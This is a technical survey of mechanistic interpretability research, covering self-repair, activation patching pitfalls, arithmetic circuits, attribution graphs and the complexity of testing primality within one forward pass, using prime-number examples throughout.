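A component can be important even if removing it hardly changes the answer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer compensated by increasing its effect. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair for single attention heads in several model families. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

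Some of this happens without any other component reacting. Just before computing its scores, a model divides the activations by a number proportional to their overall size. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. If the divisor changes from $S$ to $S'$, and the head's own contribution changes by $\Delta$, the score $s$ changes by

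$$\Delta s=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)s+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta$$

With $s=15$, $S/S'=1.02$ and $\Delta=-0.5$, the score falls by only 0.21. A 2% change in scale would hide more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. The rescaling matters less in the experiment on 4327, because the difference $d$ replaces $s$ in the formula. With $d=2$, it adds 0.04.

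When some attention heads are removed, others can make up for much of their effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier research had identified three heads that promote the right name. Removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads compensate. Removing those eight as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects would predict.

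To find such backups, Gong and colleagues remove each candidate head twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the three main heads. They then rank the candidates by how much more the removal affects the model the second time. This method ranked a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead started by removing three other heads, which did similar damage, the rate fell to 40%, so the method seems to detect backups for the particular heads removed. The researcher must already know the main heads to use it.

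Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating components work against the main signal all the time, rather than switching on as a backup, and that removing the signal reduces their opposition. To test this, they asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They then set these neurons' signal to a series of strengths $\lambda$ instead of deleting it. At $\lambda = 1$ the signal has its normal value, at $\lambda = -1$ it has the value from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is halfway between.

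A backup that switched on would contribute a constant amount until the signal became weak enough, and more after that. For most components, Ahmad and colleagues found something close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is how much component $r$ supports the correct answer, and a negative slope $\gamma_r$ means that this support grows as the main signal weakens. For one neuron in Gemma, $E_r$ rose from −2.1 in the normal run to +3.9. Of the 81 components that could be tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between.

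This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but the 81 components were not a random sample. Ahmad and colleagues chose them for their connection with words for truth and falsity, and they claim a straight line only for strengths between −1 and 1. On the "Mary" task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a straight line. There may still be real backups elsewhere. In an experiment on primes, the model may therefore use "divisible by 3" even if the answer stays "No" when the feature is deleted once. A researcher could also set the feature to several values between those for 4327 and 4323, and then remove it together with other components.

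### When the edit creates an unnatural state

Edits can also produce activations that the model would never compute on its own. On the circle that can encode a number's last digit, 3 is at 108° and 7 is at 252°. Replacing a digit's position with the average of all ten positions gives the centre of the circle, which represents no digit. Steering in a straight line from 3 to 7 cuts across the circle, and the halfway point is in the direction of 5 but only 31% as far from the centre as a real 5. If the model answers "No" there, it may be treating the number as a multiple of 5, or its later layers may be giving arbitrary results for input they never normally receive.

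*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curve that natural activations form. On the circle of digits, steering along the curve would move from 3 through 4, 5 and 6 to 7 without crossing the middle of the circle.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common methods produce unnatural activations, including sparse autoencoders and steering by the average difference between two classes. They also built a tiny network to show how such activations can mislead. The network has three hidden units, and its inputs belong to class A or class B. Natural examples of class A activate the first or the second unit, and no natural example activates the third.

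Adding the average difference between the classes to an example of class B makes the network answer "A", as intended. But for one of the two examples, the hidden units then have the values 0, 0 and 0.5, so the answer comes entirely from the third unit. Moving the edited activations back into the range of natural class A examples turns this unit off, and the answer no longer changes. The original edit changed the answer through a mechanism that the network never uses on natural inputs.

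Grant and colleagues point out that unnatural activations are harmless to many claims if the later layers ignore the unusual part. This is hard to confirm, because an edit that has no side effects on one set of prompts may have some on another. They recommend reporting how far the edited activations are from natural ones and repeating the edit in different contexts. They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations. In a small artificial test, this reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. They caution that a smaller distance makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

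### When a patch works through a dormant pathway

Patching a direction can mislead even when all the copied values come from a real run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a three-neuron network, which is easy to adapt to primes. Suppose $h_1$ and $h_3$ are 1 for multiples of 3 and 0 for other numbers, while $h_2$ is always 0. The evidence for "No" is $2h_2+h_3$. Only $h_3$ affects this sum, because $h_1$ isn't in it and $h_2$ never varies.

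The activations are (1, 0, 1) for 4323 and (0, 0, 0) for 4327. Now suppose a researcher patches the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$, which is $\phi=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The formula for patching a direction gives

$$h'=(0,0,0)+\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2}=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0\right)$$

The evidence for "No" is now 2 × ½ + 0 = 1, the same as for 4323. The patch appears to have found the feature that the network uses, but it left $h_3$ at 0 and activated $h_2$ through the difference in $h_1$.

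The same paper recommends removing the part of the direction that the output doesn't depend on, here $h_1$, and patching again. This leaves only $h_2$, which is 0 for both numbers, so the effect disappears. A surviving effect would have been evidence against the illusion. The researcher should also check how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary inputs.

Not everyone agrees that such effects are illusions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) describes a reply by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who would see well-supported cases as evidence of a real but latent causal structure. Both sides could accept that the pathway exists and can change the answer. But an explanation of the model's answer about 4323 must also show that the model used that pathway to produce it.

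Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing the effect of copying a direction with the effect of copying all the activations at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. Suppose that copying everything into the run on 4327 restores 0.6 of the difference, but copying only a direction found by training restores 0.9. The rest of the activations must then have an effect of about −0.3.

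Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces the desired answer, often finds directions that have a larger effect than replacing the whole input. In one small model that judged film reviews, patching a trained direction had almost three times that effect. Training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of to make the desired answer as probable as possible, removed most of the excess across 14 models. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found places inside the network where patching a trained direction had a considerable effect and copying everything had almost none.

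They recommend always reporting the two effects together, and measuring the second both alone and together with other positions in the same layer. If copying everything at a place has no effect, the effect of the direction is not evidence that the network uses that place. Repeating the patch with the attention weights frozen shows whether the patch works by changing which positions the model draws on.

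Comparing the sizes of the effects would not reveal the illusion in the three-neuron network, because patching the misleading direction and patching all the activations both raise the evidence for "No" by exactly 1. To detect it, a researcher still has to remove $h_1$ from the direction and patch again.

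## Trace a whole calculation

Patching can show that a direction for "divisible by 3" affects a model's answer about 4323, but not how the model got from the digits to that direction, or from there to "No". To explain those steps, researchers look for a circuit, a set of connected components that carry out the calculation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the goal of such work as a complete functional explanation of what a model does. Researchers have come closest to this goal with addition, first in small networks trained only to add.

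### Adding by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network first memorised the sums in its training data. Much later in training, it began to get new sums right, and the researchers worked out how.

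The network places each number on several circles, like the circle that can encode a last digit, and adds two numbers by adding their angles. For a modulus $p$ and a circle on which each step of 1 covers an angle $\omega=2\pi/p$, school trigonometry gives the coordinates of the sum:

$$\cos\omega(a+b)=\cos\omega a\cos\omega b-\sin\omega a\sin\omega b$$
$$\sin\omega(a+b)=\sin\omega a\cos\omega b+\cos\omega a\sin\omega b$$

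The network then gives each possible answer $c$ a score of

$$\cos\omega(a+b-c)=\cos\omega(a+b)\cos\omega c+\sin\omega(a+b)\sin\omega c$$

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

The same method could test whether 7 divides 17073. Dividing 17,000 by 7 leaves 4, and dividing 73 by 7 leaves 3, so the question is what 4 + 3 makes modulo 7. Each step on the circle is 51.4°. The number 4 lies at 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434), and 3 lies at 154.3°, with coordinates (−0.901, 0.434). The formulas give

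$$\cos=(-0.901)(-0.901)-(-0.434)(0.434)=1$$
$$\sin=(-0.434)(-0.901)+(-0.901)(0.434)=0$$

The sum is therefore at 0°, which stands for a remainder of 0, so 17073 is a multiple of 7. The answer 0 scores 1, while 1 and 6 each score 0.62, 2 and 5 each score −0.22, and 3 and 4 each score −0.90.

One circle is enough for 7 but not for 113. A step of 1/113 of a turn is only 3.2°, so an answer off by 1 would score 0.998. With a step of 52/113 of a turn, an answer off by 1 scores −0.97, but one off by 50 scores 0.998. Nanda's network added up the scores from five circles with different step sizes, and only the right answer scored well on all five.

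### A different method for the same sums

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that similar networks sometimes learn another method. They call the one that Nanda described the clock. In the pizza method, the network averages the positions of the two numbers, which takes only addition, and works from the midpoint. The midpoint of 4 and 3 on the circle for 7 is (−0.90, 0). The other pairs that add up to 0 or 7 have midpoints on the same horizontal line:

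| Pair | Midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 and 6 | (0.62, 0) | 0.62 |
| 2 and 5 | (−0.22, 0) | 0.22 |
| 3 and 4 | (−0.90, 0) | 0.90 |

Pairs that leave different remainders have midpoints on different lines through the centre, so the network can get the answer by detecting which line the midpoint is on. The lines divide the circle into slices, which explains the name.

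The distance from the centre is $|\cos(\omega(a-b)/2)|$. A network that uses the pizza method should therefore give the right answer a smaller lead for 2 + 5 than for 3 + 4, whereas the clock method gives both the same lead. Two networks can get every sum right and have number embeddings that form the same circles but use different methods. Zhong and colleagues could switch networks between the methods by changing how much the networks used attention, and some networks used both methods at once. A researcher who found circles for remainders in a language model would still have to find out how the model uses them.

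Researchers also trained these networks only on modular sums. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that it was unclear whether the findings would extend to general-purpose language models, which they went on to study, or to other operations.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues traced short calculations such as "226 − 68 =" in four language models that had no special training in arithmetic, and concentrated on Llama 3 8B, which reads each number up to 1,000 as one token. They replaced the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its activations from an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed.

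A few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. A probe could not read the answer reliably from that position before layer 16 of 32.

To check that they had found the whole circuit, the researchers replaced every other component's output with its average over arithmetic prompts. They scored the result by

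$$F(c)=\frac{\mathrm{NL}(c)-\mathrm{NL}(\varnothing)}{\mathrm{NL}(M)-\mathrm{NL}(\varnothing)}$$

where NL is the score of the correct answer as a share of the highest score of any token. It is measured with only the circuit $c$ intact, with the whole model $M$ intact, and with nothing intact. The circuit scored 0.96 on average across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which Nikankin and colleagues describe as 96% of the model's performance. The figure covers only problems that the model gets right, and it measures the strength of the correct answer instead of counting correct answers. The circuit also contains most of the MLP layers, so a score close to 1 is less surprising than it would be for a small part of the network.

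In the middle and late layers, the circuit still worked well when the researchers kept only 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%). They plotted how active each of these neurons was for every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when dividing the result by a certain number leaves a particular remainder. The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the problems that activated it most overlapped enough with those the rule predicts (a threshold of 0.6). By that test, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one simple rule.

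Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, because many rough rules each add a little support for certain numbers. Suppose that for 226 − 68 one neuron adds support for results from 150 to 180, another for results from 140 to 160, and a third for results that end in 8. Only 158, the right answer, gets support from all three.

Two ablation experiments support this explanation. In the first, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule. Accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, a larger drop than on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the rule, partly because other rules also supported the right answer. In the second, switching off neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not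 apply.

The model's mistakes were harder to explain. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so the mistakes did not seem to come from too few rules applying. But those neurons gave the correct number slightly less total support than in the right answers. Some neurons did not respond to problems that fit their rule, and others responded but only weakly favoured the right number.

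Whether models do arithmetic without an algorithm is partly a matter of definition, since a collection of rules that gives the right answer nearly every time could reasonably be called one. But the distinction matters in practice because column addition works for numbers of any length, while a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help with a result of 15,800. If a model tests for primality with similar rules, it could do well on numbers of a familiar size and fail abruptly on longer ones.

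### How an attribution graph works

A neuron can have several unrelated meanings, which limits what we can learn by studying neurons one at a time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Anthropic developed to trace calculations through dictionary items instead. The method uses a transcoder, which takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output. A transcoder therefore imitates a step in the calculation, whereas a sparse autoencoder, a related tool, rewrites a set of activations. In the paper's version, each item can also contribute to the outputs of later MLP layers. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, had 30 million items, with about 235 active on an average token.

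An attribution graph is a diagram of how these features led to one output token for one prompt. Each connection between an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ has a strength

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},\qquad h_t=\sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the earlier feature is, $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between the two, and $h_t$ is the total input to the later feature. If a feature for "ends in 9" has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 2. The later feature becomes active if its total input is above a threshold. To make these sums exact, Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention weights, and the rescaling inside the model, fixed at their values from the real run.

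The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. An automatic pruning step usually removes about nine tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones.

### Adding 36 and 59

When Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95, the graph contains two main paths. The first estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for adding numbers of about those sizes, which leads to one for sums near 92. The second path finds the last digit exactly. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 lead to a feature for adding such numbers, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction and still lead to the right answer.

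Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup features, because they work like entries in an addition table. They also prove that the model needs a step of this kind. Suppose a feature's input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Then its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If its input is above the feature's threshold for both sums that make 5, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of the other two. No single feature of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5", so the model has to recognise particular combinations of numbers first.

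A graph describes the transcoder's version of the calculation, so the researchers tested it by changing features in the real model. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the rest of the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact, and the model answered 98. Reversing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers suppressed the size path and left the last-digit path unchanged. These results fit the graph well, but the graph didn't predict the exact answers. The 98 looks like the result of adding 9 + 9 in the last place, but reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

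The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 is also active outside ordinary sums. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports it in tables of astronomical measurements, columns of business costs and academic references. One reference cites volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the first volume. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998. Because the feature does the same job in such different texts, it is unlikely to be an accident of the first prompt.

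Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. When they traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before. Claude's explanation is partly right, since 6 + 9 does determine the last digit. But in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry. If Claude had added that way, disrupting the last-digit path should also have disrupted the estimate of the size, and it mostly did not. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, but learned to add by a separate process that gave it no description of the method.

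### Do the accounts of addition agree?

Several other explanations of addition in language models appeared at about the same time. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes numbers as points on a helix, which combines circles for remainders with a line for size. Ameisen and colleagues report that a model retains much of its performance when its activations are reduced to the parts for size and for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. This would fit a version of the clock method that uses several circles at once.

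Baeumel and colleagues ran patching experiments that changed single digits of a sum, and they argue that models have a separate circuit for each digit. The table shows how each explanation would account for the two digits of 95. Only the last row comes from tracing 36 + 59 itself.

| Explanation | Where the 5 comes from | Where the 9 comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of heuristics | neurons for results that end in 5 | neurons for ranges that include 95 |
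| Helix | a circle with period 10 | a circle with period 100, and the line for size |
| Digit by digit | neurons that add 6 and 9 | neurons that add 3 and 5, and a carry |
| Attribution graph | a lookup feature for 6 + 9 | an estimate near 92, combined with the last digit |

All four treat the last digit as a separate problem. A feature for numbers that end in 5 can also be a region of a circle with period 10, so the first two rows may describe the same calculation at different levels. But the overlap isn't complete, because Ameisen and colleagues found important features for results that begin with 9 or 95, which waves describe poorly.

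The explanations disagree more about the tens digit. A model could get it by adding the tens digits or by estimating the size of the whole result. Comparing sums such as 36 + 59 and 41 + 54 could help decide between these, because both equal 95 but only the first involves a carry. If the model adds each digit separately, the first sum should be harder, and the right answer should have a smaller lead over other answers. If it combines a rough size with a last digit, the two sums should be about equally hard. Baeumel and colleagues deliberately left carries out of their main experiments, but they conclude from a supplementary experiment that models use the same mechanisms for sums with carries.

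The proportions of neurons also seem to conflict. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in each later layer of Llama 3 8B, whereas the circuits that Baeumel and colleagues selected for single digits contained an average of 60.3% in the same model. Nikankin's group chose neurons by how much patching each one changed the answer, while Baeumel's group chose them by how well their activity distinguished between digit sums such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3. Many neurons may reflect the digits without having much effect on the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama are also different models and may not add in the same way.

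### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small part of what the model did.

The transcoder doesn't reproduce the model perfectly. When the best version replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer research model without correction, it predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases, all of which were cases where the original was right but not very confident. To build a graph, the researchers therefore add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLPs' output. These terms guarantee that the corrected version gives exactly the same answer as the model, so the match is not evidence that the graph describes the right mechanism.

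Error terms appear in the graph as nodes that affect other nodes but have no inputs. Nobody can label them or trace them back to the question. Ameisen and colleagues describe a request, written in scrambled capital letters, for malicious software. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph did not show how the model recognised that it should refuse the request. A long number that rarely occurs in ordinary text might cause the same problem if the transcoder has no items for it.

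The graphs also treat the attention weights as given, so they show that information moved from one token to another, but not why. When Claude chose (B) as the answer to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced "B" back to a feature for the correct option, but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. Asking a model to pick the prime from a list of three numbers could produce an equally unhelpful graph, so a direct question about one number seems more promising.

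Goodfire, another interpretability company, tried the method on a calculation that earlier researchers had studied. In its *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible later year. The earlier work had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire's transcoder also had features related to larger numbers, but the most influential one promoted years above 60 almost regardless of when the war began. Goodfire selected its features using one prompt, and suggests that combining several might produce a cleaner circuit. The disagreement could also mean that a transcoder divides the calculation differently from the model.

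Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that reading a graph takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Labelling features is difficult even for addition, where researchers can check a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Using only examples from ordinary text, Ameisen and colleagues misread the feature for adding 6 and 9 as one that detects any sum ending in 5.

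The tools have become easier to use since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, and people can explore the graphs on Neuronpedia. The Jacobian lens of July 2026 needs no labelling, so a researcher could look at its list of words first and then decide whether to spend several hours on a full graph. But even if the list included "divisible", it wouldn't show how the model had arrived at that.

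### What a primality circuit would need

There seems to be no published circuit that a language model uses to test whether a number is prime, or whether it is divisible by another, although a broader study of arithmetic could include one. Nikankin and colleagues found circuits for arithmetic that include division, but their task requires the model to produce a quotient. Goodfire found a feature in GPT-2 that promotes even years after odd ones, and another that promotes years ending in 0 or 5. Both make certain numbers more likely as the next output, whereas a primality test has to detect a property of a number in the question. The first feature is also active before the second half of phrases such as "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast in general more than even numbers.

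A circuit that tested 17077 for divisors would first have to combine its tokens, as in the earlier example of division by 7. With $u=170$ and $v=77$, the general rule for a prime $p$ is

$$n \bmod p=\bigl(100\,(u\bmod p)+(v\bmod p)\bigr)\bmod p$$

As with addition, a single feature that adds up separate contributions from the two tokens cannot do this, even for 3. Its inputs for 17076 and 16977 add up to the same total as its inputs for 17077 and 16976, because each pair uses the tokens 170, 169, 76 and 77 once. Only the first two numbers are multiples of 3. A feature that is active for both of them must therefore also be active for 17077 or 16976. The model needs an intermediate step, such as lookup features for pairs of remainders or a clock for each divisor.

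For each prime $p$, there are $p$ pairs of remainders that make the whole number divisible. The 31 primes up to 127 give about 1,700 pairs, compared with 100 in an addition table for last digits. These pairs are enough for a complete test of numbers up to 17,160. Testing all five-digit numbers would take the primes up to 313 and about 9,200 pairs. A large model has room for that many lookup features, so size alone doesn't rule out a complete test in a single forward pass. But training would also have to produce the test, and most of its features would rarely be useful. Most composites of this size have a prime factor below 30, so a model has little to gain from learning to test for divisibility by 113.

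Breccia and colleagues review earlier attempts to train neural networks on primes, which had limited success. Some networks predicted the gaps between primes, but only over restricted ranges, and they became less accurate as the numbers grew. They also cite theoretical arguments that standard statistical methods cannot compress the pattern of primes. A few lines of code can generate every prime, so these arguments concern what a network can learn from examples, not whether a short method exists.

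The circuit would then have to combine the results for all the divisors, giving "No" if any of them divides the number and "Yes" otherwise. "Yes" is harder to trace, because an attribution graph shows only active features, and the reason for calling 17077 prime may be that every "divisible by" feature is inactive. A model could favour "Yes" by default unless it detects a divisor. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a similar circuit for questions about people, in which "can't answer" features are active by default and features for familiar names suppress them. Researchers found this circuit by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person.

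A "No" answer is therefore a sensible place to start. Someone could trace the answers for 4317, which is 3 × 1439, and for the prime 4327, and look for features active only for 4317. If one seems to detect multiples of 3, they could suppress it in the real model, see whether the answer changes, and then repeat this with other multiples of 3. The graph might instead show a feature for 4317 itself that leads directly to "No", which would suggest the model had memorised the answer.

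Another test would use the circuit for a simpler question. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) uses cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs on another. A researcher could find the circuit that answers "Is 4317 divisible by 3?", replace the activations outside it with averages, and ask the model whether 4317 is prime. If "No" kept its lead over "Yes" for 4317 and other multiples of 3, but not for multiples of 7, the model would probably be using much the same calculation for both questions.

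All of this applies to answers the model gives immediately. Written trial division, like GPT-4's for 19997, takes hundreds of tokens, and an attribution graph explains only one. A researcher could choose to trace just the tokens that matter most, such as the "not" in "not divisible by 113", but would first have to identify them. Anthropic says that tracing the thousands of words modern models write when they reason will require better methods, and perhaps AI help to interpret the results.

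## How complete an explanation can be

Tracing a single answer takes hours today. Better tools should shorten that, but some of the difficulty may remain however good the tools get. A forward pass may be too short to properly test whether a long number is prime, more than one explanation may fit the same model, and a complete explanation may be too long for anyone to follow.

### What one forward pass can compute

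A model uses the same number of layers for 17 as for a 200-digit number. Zhang and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 could not test primality in a single pass. They relied on a result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer computing with limited precision can solve, in one pass, only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if logic circuits of a fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which outputs 1 if at least half of its inputs are 1.

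Zhang and colleagues then claimed that primality lies outside TC0 unless standard conjectures are false. They correctly noted that every problem in TC0 is also in L, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. But they added that a primality test in L would make it possible to factor any number with very little memory. This doesn't follow, because a test can show that a number is composite without finding a factor. By a theorem of Fermat, if $n$ is an odd prime, dividing $2^{n-1}$ by $n$ leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing $2^{14}$, or 16,384, by 15 leaves 4, which shows that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

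Whether primality is in L is an open question. The usual conjectures don't settle it, because nobody has shown that primality is among the hardest problems that computers can solve in a reasonable time.

Allender, Saks and Shparlinski (1999), in *A Lower Bound for Primality*, proved something weaker. They first showed how a device that recognises primes could detect multiples of 3. To test 17063, we add random multiples of 3 and use the device to check whether each sum is prime. Adding 30 gives 17093, which is prime, so 3 does not divide 17063. If we start from 17079, every sum is a multiple of 3, so none is prime except possibly 3 itself.

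Such a device can also help count the ones in a string of bits. For example, we can turn 1101 into the number 64 + 16 + 0 + 1 = 81 by using powers of 4 as place values. Each power of 4 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3, so 81 leaves the same remainder as 3, the number of ones. The remainders for enough small primes determine the exact count, and therefore whether most of the bits are ones.

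A primality test is therefore at least as powerful as a majority gate, in the sense that fixed-depth circuits can compute majority using primality tests. Razborov and Smolensky had already shown that fixed-depth circuits made of certain weaker gates need an enormous number of gates to compute majority, so the same is true of primality. This doesn't settle whether TC0 contains primality, because TC0 circuits have majority gates.

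| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| One pass of a limited-precision transformer solves only problems in TC0 | proved |
| Efficient fixed-depth circuits cannot test primality with AND, OR, NOT and gates that count modulo one fixed prime | proved |
| Primality is outside TC0 | open |
| For any limited range, a fixed-depth circuit can store all the answers | proved |

The last row matters most for 17077, because a model could have memorised which numbers of that size are prime. The next table shows how quickly memorising becomes impractical as numbers grow. Its middle column gives the number of primes that trial division might have to try.

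| Numbers with up to | Primes to try | Storage for one yes or no per number |
|---|---|---|
| 5 digits | 65 | 12.5 kilobytes |
| 10 digits | 9,592 | 1.25 gigabytes |
| 20 digits | 455,052,511 | 12.5 billion gigabytes |

No existing model could store the answers for all 20-digit numbers. A cleverer test might need far less room, but nobody knows whether one exists that fits into a fixed number of layers. Without it, an immediate answer about such a number has to rest on partial evidence. If a model has found no prime divisor up to $B$, the chance that a number near $n$ is prime is about

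$$P\approx 1.78\,\frac{\ln B}{\ln n}$$

as long as $B$ is well below the square root of $n$. For a number near $10^{20}$ that has no divisor up to 127, this gives 19%, so "No" would still be the better guess. Checking every prime up to a million would raise it to only 53%. For 17077, the 31 divisions up to 127 settle the question.

This limits what a model can determine about a number, but it doesn't prevent researchers from fully explaining the model's answer. For example, "It found no divisor up to 127, so it answered Yes" could be a complete explanation of a badly supported answer. The limit also applies only to a single pass. When Zhang and colleagues prompted their models to think step by step, the error rate on their 500 primes fell to 10% or less, though it would also have fallen if the models had just started answering "Yes" by habit.

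### When several explanations fit

Two different explanations can both be true. Barez and colleagues mention that in the 1990s, researchers described some neural networks as finite-state automata, machines that move between a few states as they read their input. An automaton for division by 3 needs only three states, one for each remainder. If it is in state $r$ and reads the digit $d$, it moves to state $(10r+d) \bmod 3$. On 17079, it passes through states 1, 2, 2, 0 and 0. A running digit sum goes through 1, 8, 8, 15 and 24, which leave the same remainders when divided by 3. Both descriptions correctly predict that the model will detect a multiple of 3. They differ only on whether the activations ever represent a number such as 15, which a probe could check.

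*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) includes this dependence on the level of detail in its definition of an interpretation. Under that definition, any circuit is an interpretation of itself, though a useless one, and choosing a different level gives a different interpretation. This is no more a problem than being able to describe the same program in Python and in machine code.

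A more serious problem arises if incompatible explanations pass the same tests. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that one behaviour can yield several circuits, depending on how the researcher does the analysis. Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that many different algorithms can match the same network. For example, a model might pass tests for both a digit-sum rule and a memorised list when it uses only one of them.

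These tests come from causal abstraction, a formal version of activation patching. A researcher writes down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as "3 divides the number", and looks for the part of the network that matches it. She then copies the activations of that part from one run into another. If the variable comes from 4317 and everything else from 4327, the algorithm outputs "No", and the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two outputs match.

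To find the matching part, the researcher trains an alignment map, which reversibly rewrites the activations in new coordinates. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm matches any network that gives the same answers. The proof assumes that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can be set to produce any output. The map can then do all of the reasoning itself by decoding the whole input, computing the algorithm's variable, and choosing activations that make the network give the required answer.

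They demonstrated this on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, for the order of the names. With a complicated map, the algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly, although those models could not do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect agreement from the start.

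There is good evidence against the most alarming reading of this result. When the researchers tested a map on names that were not in its training data, agreement was low, so the map had learned something about particular names rather than a general rule. Testing on new numbers would be an equally simple safeguard for primality. Linear maps also tracked the model's actual ability much more closely than complicated ones did. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps for this reason, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that there was no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form. Restricting the search to linear maps might therefore miss little.

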